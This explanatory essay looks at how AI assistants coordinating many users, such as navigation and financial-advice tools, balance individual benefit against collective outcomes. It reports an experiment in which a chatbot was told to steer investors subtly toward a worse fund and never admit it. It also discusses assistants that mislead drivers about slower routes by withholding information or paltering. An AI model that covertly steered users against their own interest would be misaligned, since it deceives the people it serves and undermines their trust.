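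In the second experiment, the researchers measured distinctiveness by how popular each title was in the outside world. An agent that recommended the same obscure podcast to all 348 participants would therefore have scored as highly distinctive. The experiment gives weaker support for relying on personalization than it seems to, because a developer who wants to predict crowding needs to know how often two users get the same item.

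Most of the personalized agents also failed to reproduce differences between people. Participants who made unusual choices were generally no more likely to get unusual choices from their agents. Agents given a person's actual choices, such as films, did better, especially when they picked a whole set at once. But they also chose more popular titles and a narrower range than agents given only a general profile.

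People can each choose from a narrower range of options without crowding into the same ones. Someone who always eats at the same three restaurants leaves more room at all the others. But when people's ranges narrow, fewer of them try a newly opened restaurant, so later diners have less to learn from.

Sandra Matz, one of the researchers, wants designers to build agents that broaden people's choices, for example by introducing randomness, according to Columbia Business School. The study also suggests a dial that would let users set how much exploration they want. Randomness that a developer adds for everyone is decorrelation, but if a user has turned up the dial, the same randomness can also count as personalization, because that user asked for surprising suggestions.

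### Fit and chance in simulated science

Fazelpour and colleagues compared randomized and personalized advice in a simulation of research teams. The personalized AI looked at all 20 of a team's decisions and recommended the one change that would help that team most, choosing from the ten decisions it could advise on.

Personalized advice substantially improved results when the ten decisions were closely linked to the other ten, a case where randomized advice had failed. When teams asked the AI only occasionally, personalized advice also preserved as much variety as there was without AI, or slightly more. Randomized advice never preserved that much.

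The researchers also built a system to test whether fit was responsible for the benefit. Like the uniform advice, it copied all ten settings from an existing team, but it picked the team whose settings would work best with the asking team's other ten decisions. It did substantially better than uniform advice, so much of the benefit came from fit, and the variety was largely a by-product of differences between the teams.

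But when the two sets of decisions were completely independent, randomized advice did slightly better than personalized advice, however often teams asked. Two teams with the same ten settings then get the same personalized recommendation, because their other differences no longer affect the answer. Drivers with different jobs but the same taste for coffee are in a similar position.

Fazelpour and colleagues suggest another possible reason. An AI that always names the best single next step can lead a team to a combination that no single change improves, even though a much better combination is several changes away. A version that could suggest two changes at once did better.

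The personalized system had an unrealistic advantage because it could predict the result of every change exactly. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same. A real assistant would also have to learn about habits and constraints that research teams rarely write down.

### Different reasons, the same fund

Financial advice can use a lot of personal information and still lead most people to the same answer. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades. Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare changes among new users with changes among other investors.

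Adopting the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds all the stocks on a broad list, so its investors depend less on any one company. People who own only a few stocks take risks that earn them no extra expected return. Adopting the assistant reduced the expected return lost this way by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the less diversified investors.

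*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), by Baldinger's doctoral adviser, reports that in December 2025 the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to name specific investments, then reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. This is good evidence that the advice changed what people bought, since investors' interest in index funds is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same schedule.

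Investors were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, but 54% of the AI's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund, VTI, which covers nearly the whole US stock market. The assistant might accurately tell one investor that half their savings are in a single technology company and another that they own only bank stocks, then recommend VTI to both.

This agreement helped people because a broad index fund doesn't fill up like a restaurant. It can issue new shares, and it divides each new dollar among thousands of companies. Gupta still worries that so many recommendations go to a handful of funds.

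Advice that converges on a few companies is more worrying, because a rush of buyers can push up the price they all pay. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios and chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026), Xiaoxue He reports that access to ChatGPT makes small investors' trading decisions more alike, and argues that this can turn their scattered trades into a coordinated force in the market.

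### When a label changes the advice

Personal details can also make advice differ when it perhaps shouldn't. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated people following its answers throughout their lives. More than 99% would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds. But the model recommended a smaller share of stocks when women had written the requests. Simulated people who followed the advice given to men had about 5% more wealth at retirement than those who followed the advice given to women.

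To find out why, the researchers took requests that didn't mention the writer's gender and added a random label, such as "I am a man." About a third of the gender gap in recommended stock holdings arose because the model answered the same request differently depending on the label. The rest arose because men and women wrote different requests.

The part due to the label isn't decorrelation, because it depends on who the user is. It would be good personalization only if being a woman were itself a reason to own fewer stocks. (Whether the difference is unfair is a separate question.)

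Differences in how people ask aren't always a good basis for different advice either. The model also recommended fewer stocks when the request came from someone who knew less about finance. When the researchers replaced people's own wording with a detailed request written by experts, the advice moved closer to the recommendations of economic theory. Some of the variation may therefore come more from how well people ask than from what they need.

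Other evidence suggests that gender labels don't always affect advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles. The recommendations reflected traits such as willingness to take risks, and the researchers found no evidence of gender discrimination.

### What the assistant can tell the user

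An assistant that sends a coffee drinker to North can explain that the road passes a coffee shop. That reason is about the user, who can check it against their own wishes and reply that they have already had coffee. An investor can likewise check advice based on their holdings, even if a million other people get the same advice. "You should own fewer stocks because you are a woman" also gives a reason about the user, but she could fairly ask what her gender has to do with it.

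"Other drivers were sent to North" describes how the assistant divided the traffic but gives a driver no reason to take South. It becomes useful if the assistant can add that South is now eight minutes faster, as it is when 55% of drivers are on North. A coffee drinker can then decide whether the coffee is worth eight minutes.

If the assistant instead divides drivers evenly to get the shortest average trip, it has no such reason to offer. Both roads take 60 minutes, and a coffee drinker sent to South misses the coffee. The assistant can say that the even split keeps traffic moving, which will persuade drivers who care about that.

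Investors were more likely to follow advice that discussed their own holdings, so a developer might be tempted to attach a personal reason to every random assignment. The assistant could send a driver to South and praise its quiet scenery, but if the draw had gone the other way, it would have sent the same driver to North and praised the coffee. Both remarks might be true, but the recommendation would have been decided by the draw.

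## How drivers respond when some are sent on slower routes

Social routing advises some drivers to take a slower road so that traffic as a whole moves faster. Its success depends largely on the compliance rate, the share of drivers who follow the advice. Some drivers care about keeping traffic moving, and researchers have tried to find out how many. Most experiments have openly asked drivers to take a detour for other people's sake. Google ran a much larger experiment that changed the routes its navigation app recommended.

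### Asking commuters to take a detour

In early 2017, researchers in the Dutch city of Enschede recruited 28 people who drove to work at least three days a week. For five weeks, a phone app sent them route advice 15 minutes before they usually left home. On two working days a week, it recommended a detour 2 to 7 minutes slower than their usual route. On the other days it recommended the usual route, so that nobody would feel they were always making the sacrifice.

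The drivers took the detour on 31% of the mornings when the app recommended it. They took their usual route on 88% of the mornings when the app recommended that, but most of them would have done so anyway, so this figure is mainly useful as a baseline. Even if drivers had taken the detour on all of the other 12% of those mornings, recommending it would still have raised its use by about 19 percentage points.

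People are more willing to take detours in surveys than on the road. When the same researchers described an imaginary commute to 211 people, 57% of the answers to comparable questions favored the detour. Answers about familiar roads were closer to what drivers actually did. At least a month before the field experiment, 22 of the participants answered a question about a detour on their own commute, and nine said they would take it. Those nine later did so 56% of the time, compared with 17% for the other 13.

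### Why they refused

After each trip, the app asked drivers to pick their main reason from a list. Those who took the detour mostly said they wanted to improve traffic. Among those who refused, only three of 13 said the detour took too long, and another three disliked it for reasons unrelated to time. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, expected the detour to be just as busy, or thought their own choice would make no difference. Nobody said they didn't want to help, though people may be reluctant to admit that.

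The drivers who thought their choice made no difference were more or less right. A couple of dozen cars can't noticeably change a city's traffic, and the experiment didn't affect anyone else's route. A citywide scheme could benefit drivers, but they might not notice. In one simulation, the benefit was 1 to 3 minutes, which is easily masked by delays from weather and traffic lights.

Drivers who refuse a slower route because their usual one looks clear are a harder problem, since social routing keeps the faster road clear when it works. At the system optimum for roads A and B from the earlier example, A takes 40 minutes and B takes 60. A driver on B who checks the traffic will see that A is half empty and may conclude that taking B was pointless, although A is half empty only because most drivers are on B.

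### When one driver in three is not enough

A compliance rate of 31% would not change the traffic on roads A and B. Suppose the assistant asks every driver to take B, 31% agree, and the rest take whichever road is faster. Half of all drivers still end up on A, because those who didn't agree keep choosing it until it takes 60 minutes, as B does. The drivers who agreed only replace others who would otherwise have taken B.

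The average trip gets shorter only once more than half of the drivers agree. If 57% agree, as in the Enschede survey, the other 43% all choose A, which then takes 54.4 minutes, and the average trip falls to 57.6 minutes. That is about half of the possible improvement from 60 minutes to 55. A developer would therefore expect the scheme to be useful based on the survey, but not based on the field experiment.

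On larger road networks, rerouting can save time even if many drivers refuse detours. In a simulation of one real network, full compliance cut total travel time by 3.6%, or about a minute on a 28-minute commute. Achieving half of that saving required about 30% of travelers to be willing to take a detour. The Enschede drivers came close to this rate, but they had volunteered for an experiment, and the average commuter is probably less willing to detour.

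In the simulation, drivers who cooperated also had to take longer detours when fewer others did, to compensate for those who didn't. This could make the scheme unstable if longer detours discouraged more people from cooperating.

### How long a detour will people accept?

Survey evidence suggests that many drivers would accept a slightly slower route. Mariotte, Leclercq and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, asked people to choose between routes in a real network. According to Vosough and Roncoli (2024), in *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, about 80% of the answers favored the slower route when it took 10% longer than the fastest one. The share fell steadily as the difference grew, and dropped sharply once the slower route took more than 30% longer.

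At the system optimum, road B takes 50% longer than road A, which is well beyond that point. But an assistant can get much of the benefit with a smaller gap between the roads, because the last few drivers it would have to move to reach the optimum give up the most time and reduce the average the least. If it moves drivers to B only until B takes 10% longer than A, 57% of drivers are on B and the average trip takes 57.6 minutes. If it stops at 30%, the average is 55.5 minutes, which achieves nine tenths of the possible saving.

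If 80% of drivers accepted a 10% sacrifice, the assistant could get 57% of all drivers onto B by asking 71% to take it. The Enschede results are a reason to doubt that 80% would accept. The size of the sacrifice had no detectable effect in that experiment, but with so few drivers and detours of only 2 to 7 minutes, it could easily have missed an effect.

Vosough and Roncoli compared what people said with what they did in two more cities, Helsinki and Amsterdam. A TomTom navigation app showed 36 drivers the fastest route and a "social" route, with travel times for both. The social routes were meant to keep cars out of residential areas or away from schools, and messages such as "Keep children safe. Take this route." explained why the city was asking. The results are therefore more about willingness to help others in general than about crowding.

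These drivers knew exactly how much time the social route would add. They took it 47% of the time in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, but only eight people used the app in Amsterdam, and the detours they accepted added less than 2 minutes on average.

Before the field test, at least 95% of the 66 people surveyed said they would take such a detour. That figure is high partly because anyone willing to spend an extra 2 minutes on a 20-minute trip counted as complying. But even when the real detours added no more than 10% to the trip, drivers took only about 60% of them.

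### Paying people, or telling them that others comply

In the survey, 6% of respondents said they would accept up to 8 extra minutes to detour around a residential area without payment, and 33% said they would for a reward of one euro. Points worth two euros, which people could spend on activities in the city, did about as well as the euro in cash. Vosough and Roncoli didn't offer rewards in the field test, so they can't say whether drivers would act on these answers any more reliably than on their answers about unpaid detours.

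A reward scheme could also spend much of its money on people who don't need persuading. Half of the drivers on roads A and B take B even without coordination, and an assistant can't easily tell which drivers would have done so on a given day. Vosough and Roncoli add that payments could lead people to drive instead of taking buses and trains.

Survey respondents accepted longer detours when they read that 90% of other drivers had complied, but figures of 50% or 70% made no clear difference. The 90% figure was made up for the survey. Drivers in the field test complied 47% of the time, so an assistant that honestly reported that rate couldn't do much to raise it.

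A voluntary scheme would also probably burden some groups of drivers more than others. In both the survey and the field test, drivers over 50 accepted longer detours, and people with university degrees accepted shorter ones.

### Care and fairness

*Give and take* (Szep, van den Berg and colleagues, 2023) compared asking drivers to give something up for others with asking them to take turns so that everyone gains. In a survey, 786 Dutch car commuters each considered 16 versions of a scheme that was already running. It would send them on a slower route on two or four days out of ten, adding 3 or 7 minutes each time. Half of the commuters read only about the benefit to traffic. The other half also read that participants' own travel times would be lower overall than without the scheme.

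The two appeals were about equally popular. The study's model predicted that between 31% and 75% of commuters would join the first kind of scheme, depending on its terms, and between 36% and 74% the second. Commuters who put great weight on caring for others were more likely to join when the scheme asked for a sacrifice, while those who put great weight on fairness were more likely to join when everyone was supposed to gain, perhaps because staying out would mean benefiting from other people's detours without taking any.

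People were also more willing to join when 80% of other drivers took part than when 20% did. The total time the scheme saved, either 40 or 75 minutes over ten days, had no detectable effect. An assistant that tells drivers how many minutes their detour will save others may therefore persuade fewer of them than expected.

Szep and colleagues worry that a scheme that relies on sacrifice could collapse. If some drivers tire of it and leave, the rest have to take more or longer detours and can see that fewer people are doing their share, so more of them leave. Their survey measured only intentions at one point in time, so it couldn't test this, but it did find that people dislike longer detours and low participation, which is consistent with the worry.

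If drivers on roads A and B took turns using A, the faster road, everyone's average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 55. But a driver who ignored the rota and took A every day would need only about 40 minutes. The scheme therefore works only if most participants think cheating is unfair or can't get away with it.

### Google changes the recommended route

An app can avoid refusals by not presenting the slower route as a request. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, *Nature Cities*, July 2026) describes an experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities over six months. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments. They then added a penalty to those segments in the Google Maps algorithm, so that it favored other routes with similar travel times. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips they observed.

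The researchers switched the whole city between the normal and the altered algorithm on consecutive days. Assigning drivers to the two algorithms at random would have hidden much of the improvement, because drivers who stay on the highway benefit when others leave it, so both groups would have had faster trips. Comparing whole days captures the benefit to everyone, including people who don't use Google Maps.

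On days with the altered algorithm, speeds on the targeted segments were about 2% higher. Across all the segments the change affected, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. A 0.35% increase saves only about six seconds on a half-hour trip entirely on affected roads, but many drivers benefited and Google rerouted very few. In Atlanta, the altered routes moved traffic from the central highway onto many roads around the edge of the city, each of which took a small share.

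This experiment is the best evidence so far that varying route advice can reduce crowding in real cities. It is weaker evidence about how drivers respond to being sent on a slower route, because Google may not have sent many of them on one. If the alternatives took about the same time, the experiment was like dividing drivers between two identical roads, which leaves nobody worse off, but if they took a few minutes longer, some drivers lost time so that others could save it.

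In their summary of the experiment, Arora and Kreidieh do not report whether Google told drivers about the change, whether an ethics board reviewed it, how many minutes the new routes added, or how many drivers followed the new recommendations. Enough drivers must have followed them to change the speeds, but there is no compliance rate to compare with the 31% in Enschede. The higher average speeds also don't show whether the rerouted drivers arrived later.

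Alternating the algorithm from day to day may also have made the change look more effective than a permanent one would be, because commuters had little chance to learn that the highway was moving faster. If it stayed faster, some of them would probably return to it and fill the space left by the drivers Google had moved.

### Does hiding the sacrifice make people comply?

These experiments differed in too many ways to show that drivers refuse slower routes when an app is open about them and accept them when it isn't. The Enschede drivers knew their commute and could tell that the detour was slower, while Google's users may have lost little or no time. The Enschede drivers were also volunteers who had to change a habit, whereas many people who open a navigation app want it to choose for them.

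Google's results do show that an app can change a city's traffic without asking drivers to make a sacrifice for others. But a driver who follows an unlabeled route hasn't agreed to a sacrifice, because nobody mentioned one. At most, the driver has agreed to let the app choose. (Whether it is honest for the app to use that trust to recommend a slower road is a separate question.)

A fair test would offer drivers the same detours and randomly choose which drivers to tell that the detours are slower. The Enschede researchers came close to this by randomly assigning each driver to get either a recommendation without context or a message that explained how the detour would help and described both routes. They found no difference in compliance, but only 25 people received and read advice to take the detour, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

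In their larger survey, the plain recommendation did worse than messages that gave more information, even though those messages stated the extra travel time. Commuters apparently wanted a reason to leave a route they knew. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who would rather be open about detours, at least where drivers have a usual route. Someone driving through an unfamiliar city has no usual route, and may follow a plain recommendation without wondering whether the route is the fastest.

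## Whether it is honest to recommend a second-best option

A second-best option is one that the adviser knows is worse for the user than another available option, given what everyone else does. When a driver asks for directions and an assistant says "Take road B", the driver will normally conclude that B is the best road for them. If B is second-best, that conclusion is false, although the assistant hasn't made a false statement. Whether this is dishonest depends partly on how lying differs from other ways of misleading people.

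### Lying, misleading and withholding

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe is false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. The lie doesn't have to succeed, so an assistant that tells a driver "Road B is faster today" when its data show that Road A is faster has lied even if the driver ignores it.

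"Take road B" isn't a lie by this definition, because it is an instruction, not a statement. This defense is weak, though, because an assistant that answered "Road B" to the question "Which road is fastest?" would be stating that road B is the fastest.

Deception covers more than lying. On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to believe something that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Misleading someone with a true statement is called paltering. People can also deceive with a command, a question or silence.

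Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. If someone hides part of a newspaper so that a friend never learns about a distant earthquake, the friend is ignorant but not mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) counted this as deception, while others call it keeping a person in the dark. An assistant doesn't have to tell drivers everything it knows, but its silence about road A is harder to defend if the driver will take it to mean that A is no faster than the recommended road.

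Both traditional definitions require an intention. Whether a language model can have one is disputed, but this hardly matters here, because the developer decides whether the assistant sends people down slower roads, and people can deceive others through a machine. The developer might say that it only wants drivers to take B and doesn't care what they believe about it. But if the plan wouldn't work once the drivers knew the truth, the developer is relying on their false belief and can't dismiss it as a side effect.

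### What "take road B" implies

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with the purpose of the conversation, so they expect the speaker to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the listener needs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person says "I'm low on gas" and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be useless if the second person knew that the station was closed, so the first assumes it is open.

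A driver can interpret "Take road B" in the same way. The assistant knows the driver wants a quick trip. If it also knew that road A was faster, it could have said "Take road A," which is just as short and more useful. So the driver assumes that, as far as the assistant knows, A isn't faster.

Theories of advice support this interpretation. According to a summary from Indiana University, the philosopher John Searle held that advisers tell people which action is best for them. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues that an adviser helps with someone else's problem without changing what the problem is, so the reasons that count are normally that person's own. Orders are different, because a parent can order a teenager to be home by 10:30 even if both know that this isn't the best time. But if the parent advises the teenager not to drink more than two beers, the teenager can ask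 what would be so bad about a third, and a parent who loses that argument has to take the advice back.

A driver can similarly ask what is wrong with road A. The answer "It's four minutes faster, but we want fewer people on it" gives a reason unrelated to getting this driver to the airport.

Defenders of second-best advice are right that an adviser can recommend an option without claiming to have found the best one. Someone who recommends a restaurant isn't claiming to have compared every restaurant in town, and nobody expects a navigation app to mention a route that would save five seconds. But a driver can reasonably assume that the app isn't leaving out a route it has identified as noticeably better.

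### Five ways to recommend a road

Suppose first that North and South both take 60 minutes, and the assistant flips a coin and recommends North. This is honest, because the driver has no better option. The driver might assume that the assistant had some reason to prefer North, but Habgood-Coote notes that advice is sometimes meant just to break a tie. The assistant should still say that the roads are equal if the driver asks, and it shouldn't invent an advantage for North.

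Now suppose the assistant has sent 55% of drivers to road B, so that A takes 56 minutes and B takes 60. It tells the next driver to take B without mentioning that A is faster. The driver wrongly believes that no road is faster, and would probably take A if they knew the truth. If the plan depends on drivers not knowing that A is faster, it is deception. The wrong may be small because the driver loses only four minutes, but a developer whose honesty rules forbid even white lies can't easily use that as an excuse.

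Giving a false reason is worse. "Take B, because there's an accident on A" is a lie, and the driver may act on it again by avoiding A on the way home or warning a friend. A true reason can also mislead. If the assistant praises B's quiet scenery to make the driver think that is why it chose B, it is paltering, as Mary did. A driver who wants to check the advice will then check the scenery instead of the real reason.

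The assistant can avoid this by presenting the slower road as a favor to others: "A is about four minutes faster, but taking B would help other drivers." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice explains that speakers can cancel an implication by adding words that rule it out. The assistant has to mention that B is slower, since a driver who hears only that B "helps keep traffic moving" may think it is also the fastest road.

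The benefit to others also has to be real. A detour saves nobody any time if another driver takes the space it frees on A, so an assistant that can't prevent this shouldn't promise a benefit. The assistant is now asking for a favor as well as giving advice, and the driver can say no.

Finally, suppose drivers have joined a scheme that openly sends them on a road up to five minutes slower for one trip in ten, without telling them which trips. Context can also cancel an implication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A driver who understands the scheme and hears "Take road B" will conclude only that B is probably the fastest road, which is accurate. The assistant withholds which trips are slower, but the driver has agreed to that.

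The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a similar situation in which two cynical negotiators routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, and each knows the other does it. Carson argues that they aren't lying, because neither is guaranteeing that what they say is true. Another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, thinks a negotiator can lie even when the falsehood fools nobody. The disagreement matters less for the driving scheme, since "Take road B" isn't a statement.

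Recommending a slower road without comment can therefore be honest if the driver understands the scheme. But someone who joined two years ago and has forgotten about it is no better informed than someone who never joined. The assistant should remind users about the scheme from time to time, make it easy to leave, and answer truthfully when anyone asks whether a particular road is the fastest.

### Would users have agreed?

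Most users have never joined such a scheme, but a developer could still argue that they would have chosen it in advance. If the assistant randomly sends 45% of drivers to A each morning and the rest to B, each driver's trips average 58.2 minutes, compared with 60 at the user equilibrium, and no trip takes longer than 60. Asking drivers for permission every morning would also be a nuisance, and those who refused would still benefit from other people's detours.

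This is a good argument that the policy is reasonable, but it doesn't make the advice honest. Honesty depends on what the driver is led to believe this morning, and an agreement that never took place doesn't change that. Friends who tell a guest she is going to a quiet dinner and then take her to a surprise party have deceived her, even if she is delighted. Most people would consider this deception harmless, but the guest learns the truth within the hour and can say whether she minded, while a driver on B may never find out.

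A driver who isn't told that a route is second-best also loses the chance to refuse it, even when they have a flight to catch that the assistant doesn't know about.

A developer might try to get consent through its terms of service, with a line such as "Recommendations may take overall traffic conditions into account." Many users won't read it. Those who do still won't learn that A is faster than B this morning, so the line doesn't correct their false belief. Carson's negotiators each know what the other is doing, and a line that users haven't noticed can't create that kind of shared understanding.

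### A disclosure that made no difference

An experiment with financial advice suggests that a general disclosure may do little even when people see it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a University of Bayreuth working paper, describes how 2,300 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index. The other 1,400 participants played banks or advisers, so Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) is wrong to report that 3,700 people made this choice.

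Each investor decided how much of 100 units to put into a fund in each of six periods. One fund charged 2 units per contribution and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first was better for contributions of up to 66 units and the second for larger ones, regardless of how the index performed. For someone contributing all 100 units, the first fund paid about 2% less.

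Some investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was randomly assigned to promote one of the two funds. According to Evidence Investor, the researchers told it to steer people subtly and never admit that it was committed to either fund. The model could identify the better fund, since it chose correctly 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

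| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid for success | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid for success | 82% | 38% |

Knowing how to choose well gave investors only limited protection against bad advice. Among those who contributed at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when either version of the chatbot promoted the worse one.

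Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference, but the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a small effect is possible. The disclosure was also vague. Investors learned that another participant, representing their bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it, so they couldn't tell which fund to distrust. A line in the terms of service about "overall traffic conditions" is vague in the same way.

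A more specific disclosure might work better. However, Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment in which persuasive chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect. Even that disclosure was less specific than "A is about four minutes faster", because it didn't show people that the product was worse for them.

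### Does a good motive make a difference?

The investors who saw no disclosure followed the chatbot without knowing that anyone wanted them to choose a particular fund. An assistant with similar instructions could probably mislead drivers just as well, even if it sent them to road B for the public good rather than to earn a commission. That motive may make the deception easier to justify, but the drivers would still be misled about road B.

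Other results may not carry over. The chatbot argued for its fund, but an assistant can name a road without arguing for it. Drivers might also respond differently to a disclosure about other people's travel times than investors did to one about a bank's bonus. Some would take the slower road because it helps others, although the Enschede drivers took it on only 31% of the mornings when the app recommended it. Drivers also make the same trip many times and may notice that A is faster, while the investors chose only once.

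Sending drivers to B also does more good than recommending the worse fund, which reduced the investor's return and benefited only the bank. Other drivers save time, and if everyone takes turns, the drivers sent to B gain on later trips. That is a good reason to consider such a scheme, but drivers can judge that reason only if someone tells them about it.

### Would the scheme survive being known?

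In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political principles: actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a principle can pass this test and still be wrong. In one of Kant's examples, a large state wants to take over a small neighbor whose land divides its territory. It can't announce the principle it is acting on, because small states would unite against it. The test is worth applying to an assistant that advises a whole city's drivers because, though it isn't a government, it makes decisions for a great many strangers.

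Flipping a coin between North and South passes the test easily, because drivers have no reason to change roads even if the developer announces the policy. Secretly sending some drivers to road B when road A is faster fails if most drivers just want a quick trip. Once they know about the policy, those sent to B will switch to A until it is no faster. An open scheme for taking turns passes if enough people join and keep to it.

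The result can depend on how broadly someone words the principle. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. A developer could likewise announce that its assistant "serves the whole community" without mentioning that it sends some users on slower roads. It would be more reasonable to require the developer to tell users what they need to know to decide whether to take part, such as how often they will get a slower road, how much time they could lose and who benefits. The developer could still keep each day's assignments private.

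Keeping them private is difficult if drivers can ask about a particular road. If the assistant confirms that a road is the fastest when it is and refuses to answer when it isn't, drivers can infer the answer from the refusal. US government agencies have a similar problem with secret documents, and sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which is called a Glomar response. An agency can be open about this practice while keeping the documents secret. An assistant could likewise refuse every question about whether its route is the fastest, but it would be more useful to tell drivers who ask.

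A policy can also fail the test for reasons that don't count against it. The philosopher David Luban suggests that failure is a sign of injustice only if people are morally justified in the reaction that defeats the policy. The mafia isn't justified in hiding from the police. A driver who leaves road B because nobody asked them to give up four minutes is better justified. But if drivers abandoned a fair scheme because of a false rumor that the detours took an hour, their leaving wouldn't show that the scheme was wrong.

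The philosopher John Rawls wanted principles of justice to work as public rules. Everyone should know the rules and know that others know them. They should be clear enough to follow, and people should be able to check whether others generally comply. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, but drivers who take a slower road for others' benefit also have reason to want to know that others are taking their turn. A developer could publish how often its assistant recommends slower roads and how evenly it divides them among users. Such a report matters more when people give up more, and few would need one for 30-second detours.

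The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued the opposite. He thought an act that would be wrong in public could be "right to do, if it can be done with comparative secrecy." One of his examples was lying. A few lies might do some good, but if everybody accepted this, people would lose their reluctance to lie and lying would spread. He concluded that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. On this view, an assistant could be right to send some drivers down slower roads without telling them, because the benefit would disappear if they knew.

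Philosophers still disagree about whether moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. Brad Hooker defends this requirement in *Publicity in morality* against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who side with Sidgwick in rejecting it.

Even if Sidgwick is right in principle, a popular assistant is a poor place to try it. Drivers can compare phones or check a second app, and any engineer who worked on the policy could reveal it. Users who found out would have reason to doubt the assistant's other advice. Sidgwick's argument also requires the people keeping the secret to be good judges of what is best for everyone. Luban points out that leaders aren't wise just because they are few. A developer could easily overestimate how much time its policy saves, and the drivers on road B can't challenge the estimate if they don't know the policy exists.

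## How doctors balance loyalty to a patient against shared resources

Doctors have argued for decades about whether they can serve both a patient and a wider group. A hospital bed used by one patient isn't available to another, and much of the money for treatment comes from shared budgets. The debate has produced precise definitions, professional codes and many surveys. An AI assistant faces a similar conflict when one road is faster for a driver but other people would benefit if that driver took another.

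### What counts as bedside rationing

Bedside rationing is when a doctor withholds a beneficial treatment from a patient to save resources for others. Ubel and Goold (1997), in *Recognizing bedside rationing*, set three conditions for it. The doctor must withhold, withdraw or fail to recommend something that the doctor judges to be in the patient's best medical interests. The main purpose must be to promote the financial interests of someone other than the patient, who could be an insurer, society at large or the doctor. The doctor must also control whether the patient gets the treatment.

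A prescription can clearly meet all three conditions. For example, two drugs lower a patient's blood pressure equally well, but the cheaper one is more likely to cause dizziness. The insurer would pay for either, and the doctor prescribes the cheaper one to save the insurer money. If the insurer refused to cover the better drug, the third condition would fail, because the insurer would be rationing the drug.

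*Professional Judgment and Justice* describes a more doubtful case of rationing. A dying man's family demands that he go to intensive care and get a breathing tube. The doctors refuse because they believe he would never leave the unit alive and that treatment would only prolong his dying. The refusal leaves a bed free for someone else, but the paper questions whether this is rationing, since the doctors believe the treatment would not benefit him. The family may disagree, though, and a shortage of beds could influence the doctors' judgment without their noticing.

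An assistant that recommends road B when road A is faster meets the first condition, which includes failing to recommend the better option. The second condition fits less well, because other drivers gain time, not money. *Identifying Bedside Rationing* (Rhee, 2011) quotes a shorter definition by Ubel and Goold that fits better, because it refers only to the service's cost to someone other than the patient.

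The third condition is the most important difference. Patients usually can't get a prescription drug without a doctor, but a driver who knows that road A is faster can take it. A doctor can therefore ration openly and still control who gets the drug, while an assistant that tells drivers road A is faster needs their cooperation to ration it.

### Whom does the doctor serve?

Norman Levinsky argued in "The Doctor's Master," an essay from the 1980s, that a doctor should serve the patient alone. Much of the case for this view rests on trust. Patients who suspect their doctor of saving money at their expense may keep quiet about symptoms or risky behavior, which makes their care worse. Another physician, Daniel Sulmasy, objected to rationing by individual doctors because two patients with the same condition could get substantially different care from doctors who ration differently.

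Ubel takes the opposing view in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, arguing that rationing is an appropriate way to control health costs and that doctors have a necessary part in it. Defenders of bedside rationing point out that a doctor can recognize when a treatment would do little for a particular patient, which can't be determined from a general rule. Ubel and a colleague also replied that there is little evidence rationing damages trust. This is only mildly reassuring if patients often don't know that their doctor is rationing.

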